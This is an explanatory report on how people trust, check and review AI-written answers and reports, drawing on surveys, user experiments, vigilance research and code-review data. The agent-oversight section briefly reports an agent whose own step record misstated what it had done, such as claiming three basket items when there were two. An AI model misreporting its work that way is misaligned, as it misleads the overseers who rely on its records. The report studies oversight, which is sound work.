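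Inflation was the only topic on which participants trusted the text significantly less when they thought AI had written it. The inflation answer contained a mistake, and the AI label may have made participants more alert to it. But the vaccine answer was also wrong, and trust in it did not fall significantly. With nine topics, one significant result could also be due to chance.

### What people say they trust

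The Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories through the polling company YouGov for its Digital News Report. It found a much larger difference in trust between search engines and AI than Li and Aral did. About 32% of people trust news from search engines, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalism organisations. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 20% trust news from AI chatbots, slightly fewer than the 22% who trust news from social media. In Britain, only 6% trust news from chatbots.

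Most of the people behind the 20% figure don't use chatbots for news. Among those who do, 44% trust the news they get there, compared with 17% of everyone else. About 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, so the two groups combine as follows:

0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 20%

The overall figure therefore mainly reflects the opinions of people who have not used the product for this purpose. Far more people have used a search engine to find news, so the 32% reflects much more experience. Comparing 44% with 32% to conclude that people trust chatbots more would be just as misleading, because the 44% covers only users and the 32% covers everyone.

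It is also unclear whether using chatbots makes people trust them or trusting them makes people use them. The Reuters Institute suggests that trust matters more for chatbots than for social media, because people choose to ask a chatbot for news but often come across news on social media by accident. People use chatbots more in countries where trust in them is higher. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that differences in trust statistically account for about 81% of the variation in use between countries (R² = 0.81), which would fit either explanation. For an organisation, the 44% is the more useful number, because employees who draft reports with AI are by definition users.

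### How often people click through

The Reuters Institute also asked people in 27 of these countries and territories how often they click through to the original news source. Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often do so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from a search engine. The Decoder reported the first figure under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources". That is true of the population as a whole, but the figure is weak evidence of how careful chatbot users are, because it is a share of all respondents and only 9% of people in these places use chatbots for news.

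The picture changes if the percentages cover only the people who use each service for news:

| | Chatbots | Search engines | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always or often click through, share of all respondents | 4% | 19% | 17% |
| Always or often click through, share of users | 42% | 44% | 36% |
| Users as a share of all respondents, from the two rows above | about 10% | about 43% | about 47% |

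The last row is the first row divided by the second. Search engines have more than four times as many users for news as chatbots, which explains nearly the whole gap between 4% and 19%. If chatbot users clicked as often as search users, the chatbot figure for all respondents would still round to 4% (0.09 × 44%). Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the report, gives the same explanation in the Reuters Institute podcast *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), saying that the 4% is largely due to low use of chatbots.

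The Reuters Institute warns that the 42% and 44% are not a fair comparison either, because people who use chatbots for news are unusually interested in it. The survey classes 38% of them as "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents, and such people might open more articles whichever tool they used. An average person who switched from a search engine to a chatbot might click less often than these early users. The figures also vary by country, from 26% of chatbot users in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

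These are people's own reports of what they do, and people may forget or want to sound careful. Web traffic records avoid that problem. According to data from the analytics company Chartbeat, cited by the Reuters Institute, visits to more than 2,500 news sites from Google's ordinary search results fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025. AI summaries probably explain part of the fall, but the data does not distinguish their effect from that of other changes in how people find news.

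People who click through to a source are not necessarily checking the answer. Of the chatbot users who click through, 51% said they wanted more detail, compared with 59% of search users. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to say they wanted to verify the story or learn about its source, but the differences between services were at most nine percentage points. A third of people who use chatbots for news also ask the chatbot how reliable a news source is, which means relying on the tool whose answers may need checking.

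### Who looks elsewhere after an AI answer

Yazan and colleagues avoided the problem of self-reporting by using a browser extension to log, with participants' consent, the addresses of the web pages they visited. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Each participant saw three correct and three incorrect answers. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but some participants saw a chatbot answer that named the Anopheles mosquito. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that opened Google's results without an AI summary, or use any other source.

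Most participants checked either all six answers or none. Of the participants, 82 (41%) opened at least one website other than an AI tool for every question, 63 (32%) never opened one, and 54 (27%) did so for some questions but not others.

Of the 63, 26 people (about 13% of all participants) neither wrote to the chatbot nor opened any other source. The other 37 or so consulted the chatbot or another AI tool at some point, but never an ordinary website.

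Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no measurable difference to whether people checked it. The researchers had matched the correct and incorrect answers in structure and made sure that the links in both worked, so participants had few clues on the screen to tell them apart. Participants opened ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this effect was small compared with the differences between individuals. Each participant mostly applied one habit to every question, rather than checking the riskier answers more, as someone with calibrated trust would.

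The people who checked hardly ever opened the chatbot's own links, although the researchers had instructed it to always provide them. These links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. Nearly everyone who looked elsewhere ran a new search, which the search button probably encouraged. A new search can show whether a fact is true, but not whether the cited source supports it. Together with Li and Aral's result on faulty links, the low use of links suggests that people are often reassured by links they never open.

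People may well check less often in ordinary life than in this experiment. Participants knew that the extension was recording their visits, had a search button in front of them and earned a small bonus for accuracy. The quiz format also encourages people to look for the right answer. But a wrong answer cost them only about ten pence, and people might check more when a mistake could harm them.

Half of the participants used a chatbot with a friendlier manner, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than the other participants, but were no less likely to check. The effect on agreement was not statistically clear once Yazan and colleagues included the correct answers, so the study needs repeating. The finding may also matter less for business reports, since most have a neutral tone.

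### People who use a chatbot and people who use a search engine

Yazan and colleagues also review earlier experiments that gave some people a chatbot and others a search engine, or gave the same people both. Chatbots consistently reduced effort in these experiments. Kaiser and colleagues asked people to choose the best of several options using either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and chose equally well. Liang and colleagues had people use both Bing Chat and Bing's ordinary search across 24 tasks. People clicked less and felt more successful with the chatbot, but their results were no better.

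Checking less did no harm in those tasks, presumably because the answers were good enough, but it matters more when the answer is wrong. Spatharioti and colleagues found that people researching consumer products with an AI search tool tended to accept its first answer, even in difficult tasks where accuracy was low. Kim and colleagues asked participants medical questions and let them consult other sources. Participants given an AI answer checked less and did worse than those without AI. Those who searched the web followed the AI less blindly, but overall accuracy remained below that of the group without AI.

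A study by Si and colleagues shows both effects. People judged factual claims using either explanations from ChatGPT or passages from Wikipedia. Those with ChatGPT were faster and about equally accurate on average, but did worse when the explanation was wrong. An organisation that measured only average accuracy and speed would conclude that the chatbot was the better tool and miss the cases in which its staff were confidently wrong.

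These experiments seem to contradict the surveys, since people say they distrust AI but accept its answers readily. Xu and colleagues found that ChatGPT users trusted their results more than Google users did, although ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent. One explanation is that the AI label lowers trust while the format of the answer raises it. Li and Aral changed only the label, and trust fell slightly at most. Xu and colleagues let people use the real products, so the ChatGPT group got a direct, well-written answer while the Google group had to piece one together.

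Participants' comments fit this explanation. In a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, several people called a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". They were judging the text by how it read, which is poor evidence of accuracy, as the first section explained. Other studies that Yazan and colleagues cite found that users rarely raise concerns about hallucination and regard it as manageable because anyone can check an answer. Anyone can check, but this protects only the users who do.

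### Whether distrust leads to checking

The records of Yazan and colleagues give the best support for the idea that people who distrust AI check it more. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open ordinary websites or other AI tools, and more likely to ask further questions of the chatbot they were already using. By a rough conversion of the model's results, someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average had less than half the average odds of opening an ordinary website for a given question.

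Yazan and colleagues describe trust as an existing attitude, but they measured it after the task. A participant who had checked six answers and found three wrong had good reason to report low trust, so checking may have caused some of the distrust. Asking the same questions before the task would have shown how much.

Li and Aral found only a weak relationship between trust and attention. Each extra point of trust was associated with about one second less on the page, and trust explained roughly 0.1% of the variation in time. The orange marks lowered both trust and time on the page, which also suggests that raising people's doubts doesn't necessarily make them investigate.

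Many people also respond to distrust by avoiding the tool, which would explain why trust is so low among people who do not use chatbots for news. A reviewer whose job is to approve AI-written drafts cannot avoid them, so low trust among the public is weak evidence that reviewers will be careful.

Distrust can also lead to errors, a problem known as underreliance. When the chatbot was right, participants were less likely to choose the correct answer if they had low trust in chatbots or thought the question was too hard for it. Trust improved accuracy when the chatbot was right and reduced it when the chatbot was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out over all six questions. More suspicion would therefore not have made this group more accurate overall.

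The Reuters Institute, Li and Aral, and Yazan and colleagues studied the general public, not employees checking documents for work. The Reuters Institute surveyed news audiences, and the other two ran experiments with people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Employees may be more careful because they know the subject and may have to answer for mistakes, or less careful because they have deadlines and a report contains dozens of claims, compared with the six that Yazan and colleagues asked about.

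A manager who receives a report from a colleague may also not know that AI was involved, whereas Li and Aral told every participant whether AI had produced the text. Deloitte's Australian client was not told that AI was involved in the citations until after publication.

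## What reviewers catch and what they miss

Reviewers who open the sources still miss many errors. In 2026, three research groups measured how many by asking people to judge AI output that was sometimes wrong. They varied whether the screen showed a record of the AI's steps, passages from the source, an AI-written explanation, or marks for uncertainty. Several aids saved time, but none clearly raised the share of errors that people found, and the explanation cut that share by almost half.

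### An agent's record of its steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent records every step in writing, with screenshots, so that the user can check its work afterwards. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

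In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks and could correct it along the way. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. The price also depends on whether the family lives in Washington State, and only two people in the whole study noticed that the agent had assumed they did not.

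In an easier task, a food order, a participant read in the record that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the basket on the website held two. Another participant noticed during the aquarium task that the agent was not using the official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Participants found the record long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays on finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with phrases that opened the relevant screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the paragraph and 15 of 23 with the checklist. The checklist also took longest, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each display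 came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

Several participants wrote that they accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked logical or because they would have done the same. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because an agent can visit the right page and still copy the wrong price from it. Although the flowchart showed the plan most clearly, it was the worst at showing the details.

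For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full record and linked each item to the matching text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
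| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All judgements correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. By these counts, the detection rate was 54% with each display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

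The change in confidence may matter more. With the ordinary record, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a firm could have asked for a second check wherever a reviewer had doubts. With the redesigned display, that difference disappeared. The green ticks on the checklist may be one reason. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own record, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick.

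These findings are all uncertain because the study had just 12 participants. Confidence about wrong answers rose by 0.85 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.88), and the interval for the time saved on recognised errors includes zero. Participants could use the browser freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday use.

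### The whole source, selected passages or an explanation

*To Believe or Not To Believe*, by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at Australia's national science agency, reports a larger experiment with a clearer result. The researchers recruited 162 Americans through Prolific and gave them three popular science articles about threatened animals. For each article, an AI had filled in five fields: the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. The researchers had then replaced an average of 30% of the answers with plausible false ones.

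Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect. One group of 54 had the whole article as a PDF. Another had the three paragraphs that an ordinary search formula ranked as closest to the answer's wording. The last group had an AI-written explanation and could not open the article. Irons and colleagues excluded people who hardly looked at the material, so the results show how well people check answers when they do look at it.

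| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgements correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Detection rate (estimated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (estimated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

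The detection rates come from the two rows above them. Accuracy counts the right answers that people accepted plus the wrong ones they rejected. The acceptance rate counts the same right answers plus the wrong ones that people accepted. If d is the detection rate and 30% of answers are wrong, subtracting one from the other gives:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3d − 0.3(1 − d) = 0.3(2d − 1)

For the group with explanations, the left side is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so d is about 0.40. This group missed about six of every ten wrong answers, while the group with passages missed about two.

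Overall accuracy does not show this, because the differences in that row are small enough to be due to chance. The explanation group rejected hardly any right answers, which made up for most of the errors it missed. If only 5% of answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have scored 95%, compared with 90% with the whole article and 84% with passages. A firm that scored its reviewers by the share of correct judgements would then choose the aid that lets most errors through.

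Irons and colleagues explain the result with earlier research on automation, which distinguishes software that gathers information from software that recommends a decision. Participants had to reach their own decision from the passages, whereas the explanation came with a verdict, and people who receive a verdict tend to think less about the material.

The way the researchers produced the explanations probably strengthened the effect. They instructed the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, but told participants that a different AI would judge whether the answer was correct. Participants therefore often saw a false answer supported by what looked like an independent check, although the model sometimes admitted that the answer was wrong and the researchers kept those explanations. Explanations from a model instructed to look for faults might well help people catch more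 errors, so 40% should not be taken as the typical detection rate with AI explanations.

Participants who saw the explanation also gave much higher trust ratings to the AI that had written the answers, though they trusted the explanation itself no more than other participants trusted the article or the passages. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accepted more answers concluded that the AI must be accurate. Office reviewers who find few errors could similarly conclude that the drafts are good and check the next ones less carefully.

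### Lists and summaries

The aids made no clear difference to accuracy on the two simple fields, location and technology. On the other three, where the answer was a list or a summary, people with explanations accepted far more answers and were less accurate than people with the whole article. People with passages accepted fewer answers than either of the other groups.

A single fact is easy to refute. If the AI answers "Alberta, Canada" and any of the three paragraphs mentions Scotland, the reader can see the error. A false main finding can be harder to refute, because the reader has to check each part of the answer and the parts may come from different places in the article. For one article, the false answer was that feeding predators led to a 35% rise in the breeding success of a rare grouse and a 70% drop in predator sightings. The article actually found that raids on nests fell from 53%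 to 22% and that the number of chicks per hen rose by 130%.

Three paragraphs may not contain every item in a list. The search also used the answer's wording, so when the answer was false, it looked for paragraphs that resembled it and may have missed the one with the correct information. People seem to have rejected answers they could not confirm, which is underreliance when the answer is right. An explanation has no such visible gaps, because it covers the whole list in a few fluent sentences. Irons and colleagues suspect that people accepted the easy answer when checking was hard. They did not plan this comparison in advance and describe it as preliminary, but it is relevant to office work because reports consist largely of lists and summaries.

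### Marking what the AI is unsure of

Uncertainty marks might avoid the problem by flagging doubtful passages instead of justifying them. The orange marks in Li and Aral's experiment lowered trust, but participants had no links to open. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave participants both links and a search panel.

In one study, 192 Americans, nearly all with degrees and none working in medicine, answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an AI answer, and half of these answers were wrong. One group of 48 saw only the AI's answers. A second group also saw a single uncertainty score for each whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. The last group saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading where the model was less certain of the word.

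The diagram seems to have mainly reduced web searches when the AI was right, without adding searches when it was wrong. People who saw the diagram searched on 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and on 16% when it was right. People without marks searched on 34% of questions overall, with no clear difference between the two cases. People with the diagram also opened the AI's links less often, on 32% of questions compared with 56% for people without marks.

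Fewer searches would be a benefit if decisions stayed as good, and they did stay about the same:

| Uncertainty marks | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Diagram with a score per argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on individual words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

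None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. People accepted about half of the wrong answers with or without the diagram. Shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, apparently whether the AI was right or wrong. Perhaps the many unshaded words reassured people more than the shaded ones worried them.

The marks were also poor guides. The whole-answer score and the diagram relied on the model's own reports of how sure it was, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Searching the web does not help someone who cannot interpret the results. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but answered only half of the questions correctly. A reviewer without tax training might have the same difficulty with a tax report.

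### Whether the aid leads to the evidence

These experiments suggest that an aid helps when it takes the reviewer to the evidence and does harm when it supplies another persuasive text. The comparison of passages with explanations supports this most directly. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) also lists several earlier studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. The diagram fits this pattern only partly. It drew people away from the links, as a substitute for evidence would, but did not measurably worsen their answers.

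An experiment at the University of Copenhagen fits less well. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict of true or false. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to "do more research", and two source documents were one click away on the same screen. Some participants also saw an AI explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

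People used 39% of the wrong verdicts when the AI explained its verdict, 32% when it explained its uncertainty and 36% when it explained nothing. These differences could easily be due to chance. Explanations did reduce reading, with 55 to 57% of people who had them opening all the documents, compared with 83% of those who did not. But most people still read something, and some said that comparing the explanation with the documents helped them spot faulty reasoning. Participants in the Australian experiment could not make this comparison, because the explanation replaced the article. An explanation is probably most harmful when the reviewer has nothing else to read. Participants also lost nothing by choosing more research, and they chose it for 27% of the correct verdicts too. Reviewers with a deadline have a stronger reason to accept the AI's verdict.

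The result that most contradicts the simple rule comes from *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), in which specialists with PhD-level training checked claims in AI-generated research reports on their own subjects. The claims included 143 hidden tests with known answers, 120 of them false because the researchers had altered real sentences. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the tests correctly. Checking software then searched the literature and, where its verdict differed from a specialist's, presented its reasons and evidence. The specialist decided which case was stronger. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and to 90.9% after three, with better software each time.

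More AI-written argument made these reviewers much better, and they did not simply defer to it. In the first round, the software was right and the specialist wrong on 40 test claims, and the specialist accepted the correction on 32 of them. On 23 others, the specialist had initially been right and the software wrong, and the specialist changed a correct judgement only four times.

The gain came partly because the specialists had judged each claim and written down their reasons before they saw the software's argument, so they had something to compare it with. The software also gave an argument only when its verdict differed from theirs. This gave them a reason to look again, whereas arguments supporting a draft can lead reviewers to stop checking. The mix of claims also helped, because five in six test claims were false and software that leaned towards rejecting claims would have improved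 the score. With mostly true claims, the same software would have raised more false alarms, and the gain might have been smaller.

A more accurate rule would therefore be that AI-written text helps reviewers who have judged the claim themselves and can open the evidence, but harms those who read it instead of judging the claim or opening the evidence. This is an inference from studies with different tasks and participants, because no single experiment has compared all of these arrangements.

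### How closely the experiments resemble review at work

An auditor who signs a report knows the subject and may lose a client over an error, unlike someone who judges 15 answers about wildlife for a small payment. This should make the detection rates in these experiments lower than those of professional reviewers. But participants knew they were there to look for mistakes, and between 30% and about two thirds of the answers were wrong, depending on the experiment, so they had frequent reminders to be suspicious. Reviewers at work may check hundreds of correct claims between errors, so in this respect the experimental rates should be too high.

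Expertise does not guarantee a better result. Huang and colleagues' specialists had all published in their field, chose the reports they felt most confident about and knew that hidden tests affected their pay, but they still got about four in ten of the test claims wrong. Their task was much harder than checking a popular article, though. The project took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, while Irons and colleagues' participants needed less than a minute per claim.

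The errors differ too. Replacing Scotland with Alberta makes a statement plainly false once the reader finds the right paragraph. *DealsFlow* (2026) describes software that drafts reports on start-ups for investors. Two reviewers went through 20 of its reports and found that 14 needed correction. Of the 29 corrections, 12 toned down overstated or only partly supported claims, eight removed or replaced unsupported claims, six added important points missing from the draft, and three repaired citations.

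Overstatement is hard even for experts to judge. In *NewsBench* (2026), a study of AI-written news, experts agreed relatively little on whether claims were factual. Professional fact-checkers then reviewed over 200 claims that the experts had accepted and an AI judge had rejected. For 60% of them, the AI judge was right or the claim was at least doubtful. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Reviewers of real reports may therefore miss more errors than people looking for planted ones, because a claim's accuracy often depends on words like "all".

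The comparisons between aids are probably more reliable than the detection rates themselves, because every group in an experiment faced the same kind of error for the same pay. However, they provide little evidence on whether reviewers notice omissions. Irons and colleagues asked participants only whether a given answer was right, as did Villavicencio and colleagues. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues included a task in which the agent had to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe website. The agent failed in five of ten attempts, mostly because it had not scrolled down to the appetiser section. One participant noticed that the list had five of the six recipes and accepted it as "probably good enough", which may be true for recipes but not for the clauses of a contract.

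## Reviewer fatigue, volume and loss of skill

Most participants in the experiments on review aids judged only 8 to 15 answers each. Reviewers at work may check hundreds of claims a week for years. When errors start to get through, people often blame fatigue, but they use that word for at least four problems: attention that fades during a session, errors so rare that the reviewer stops expecting them, deference to a tool that is usually right, and too little time for each document. Rest helps with fading attention but does little about the others. Reviewers may also lose their checking skills over the years because software does most of the checking.

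### Attention over a session

During the Second World War, British radar observers searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the signals on their screens as a flight went on, despite long training and an obvious reason to concentrate. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he had people watch a pointer move round a clock face in steps for up to two hours and report the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of such research, puts the fall in accuracy at about 10% after the first 30 minutes, followed by a slower decline. In many later experiments the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

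*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in vigilance in Mackworth's studies. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second pauses every five minutes made the decline much smaller.

Psychologists still disagree about why observers miss more signals over time. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, want to be surer before they report one, or stop looking for a while. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that observers had become more cautious about reporting signals, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they had become less able to tell signals from the background. The cause would affect the remedy in an office, since a reviewer who has become too cautious might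 only need permission to flag doubtful claims, while one who has stopped looking needs a break.

The effect should be weaker in fact-checking than in watching a clock, because a false sentence stays on the page, unlike a momentary double step, and because checking is more varied. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 signal sources at once and found little or no decline over several hours, although they missed some signals throughout. A reviewer who reads a finished draft and waits for something to look wrong is probably more like Mackworth's observers than one who keeps opening sources.

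Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, found no decline over a session in how people judged AI-assisted texts. In the study, 251 judges read pairs of short opinion pieces and chose which one they thought a human had written. Every writer had access to a chatbot, but Tabach warned some that software would scan their work for AI. Judges chose the unwarned writer's text as the human one 45.87% of the time in the first third of a session, 45.74% in the middle third and 46.03% in the last.

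That result is weak evidence about fact-checking. The judges had no sources to open, and they relied on a 150-word preview for 76% of their answers. They judged about eight pairs each on average, so most sessions were probably too short for attention to fade, and anyone who got bored could leave. The question also had no right answer in most cases, because both writers had usually used AI, so the judges started close to guessing and couldn't get much worse.

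A direct test would count the errors people miss in each hour as they spend several hours checking AI-written reports against their sources. There may be no such study yet. Until there is one, the half-hour figure from the clock experiments is a reason to try short breaks, but it should not become a rule about how long a reviewer can work.

### Errors that are rare

Even people who are fresh also miss things because they seldom appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping pictures. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

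Research on airport baggage screening suggests why reviewers may miss errors that are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when threats are rare, people become less willing to report one, decide more quickly that a bag is safe, and look at fewer of the objects in it. Some misses are slips by people used to pressing the "no" button. A reviewer who has just clicked "correct" fifty times could make the same slip, and being able to go back and change an answer would help.

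Professionals also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans as a single set, half of which showed cancer. The radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily work. The scans were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap, though people may also try harder in a session that is obviously a test.

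People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who sees broken links every day may get very good at spotting them but still miss an invented quotation if one appears only once a year.

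The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which participants missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, possibly because the task was easy. All of these people were also searching images rather than checking claims. The effect may be weaker when a reviewer has to open the source for every claim than when they read through quickly, because a full check gives them less opportunity to stop early.

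### Deference to a tool that is usually right

Unlike the rare-target effect, automation bias depends on the machine output the reviewer has seen. There is no single figure for its size comparable to Wolfe's. The usual reference is Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of many experiments. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, summarise the review as concluding that experts show the bias too and that neither training nor instructions have prevented it.

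Following a good tool is often sensible, which is partly why the habit is hard to break. But the organisation is then paying for two checks and getting one. Suppose that software flags 80% of the errors in a draft and a reviewer working alone would find 70%. If the two work independently, both miss only 6% of the errors (0.2 × 0.3). If the reviewer looks only at what the software has flagged, at least 20% escape, however skilled the reviewer is. In practice, people and software tend to miss the same errors, so the benefit of a second check is smaller than in this example.

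Flags can also draw reviewers' attention to minor problems. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that programmers who reviewed code with AI help reported a larger number of minor issues but not of serious defects.

Reviewers may check more independently if they judge each claim before they see the software's verdict. Specialists in Huang and colleagues' study worked in this order and rarely changed a correct judgement afterwards. A manager could therefore hide the software's flags until the reviewer has finished, which is likely to do more good than a reminder to stay critical.

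### Why a more accurate AI can lower the detection rate

Better AI makes errors rarer and makes the AI more reliable, so it gives reviewers two reasons to find a smaller share of the errors that remain. The number of escaped errors can still fall, because it depends on both rates:

escaped errors = number of claims × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found in their experiment, people would miss about 35 targets in 1,000 images if half the images contained one (500 × 7%), and about three if 1% did (10 × 30%). The number of misses falls because targets are fifty times rarer, while the miss rate is only about four times higher.

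An improvement in AI may be much smaller than that. The next table assumes 1,000 claims and an AI whose error rate falls from 5% to 2%:

| Error rate | Detection rate | Errors in the drafts | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 50 | 10 |
| 2% | 70% | 20 | 6 |
| 2% | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 2% | 30% | 20 | 14 |

Fewer errors escape as long as the AI's error rate falls by a larger factor than the share of errors that reviewers miss rises. Here the error rate falls by a factor of 2.5, so the share missed can rise from 20% to 50% before the organisation is worse off. If reviewers stopped checking, the AI's error rate would have to fall to 1% to match the original result.

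These figures are per 1,000 claims, but organisations usually produce more drafts when each one costs less. If the organisation in the second row doubled its output, 12 errors would go undetected in the same period, more than the 10 it started with. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to spot.

### More documents than reviewers can read

The best evidence on volume comes from software companies, where an electronic record shows who reviewed what. Developers submit changes to a program as "pull requests", and a colleague normally reviews each one before the company merges it into the product. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers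 between January 2024 and April 2026.

The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably did not cause all of this increase, and He and colleagues put its contribution at about 1.5 times the earlier output in their more cautious estimate. More developers were also submitting code, so the total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review.

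| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers' individual output suggests that carelessness does not explain the second row. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company's total is consistent with this, since 21% of a volume 3.1 times as large is about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, shared among 1.5 times as many reviewers. People seem to have done as much careful reviewing as before but spread it over far more code. By the same rough arithmetic, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Comments are only a crude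 sign of care, because a reviewer can read code closely and have nothing to say.

There is also little sign that reviewers trusted AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and allowed for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. They were no less likely to have a human reviewer. The drop in human review therefore looks more like the result of a shortage of time than of automation bias. Part of the drop was also deliberate, because late in the study the company began sending some code through AI review and automatic approval.

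### What flat merge and revert rates show

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change ("reverts") fell slightly. Managers could read these figures as proof that less human review did no harm.

The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because reviewers can keep it high by approving code without reading it. Reverts are better evidence, since somebody has to find a fault after the merge. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, which seems fair. Their measures would miss unnoticed faults and code that works but will be hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI mostly for safer changes.

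An organisation that produces reports should be even more cautious than a software team about treating a flat number of complaints or corrections as evidence that reviewers miss few errors. A bad code change may crash a program within hours, but a false footnote can sit in a report for years without causing a visible problem. Australia's employment department had already published Deloitte's report when an outside academic looked up the books it cited.

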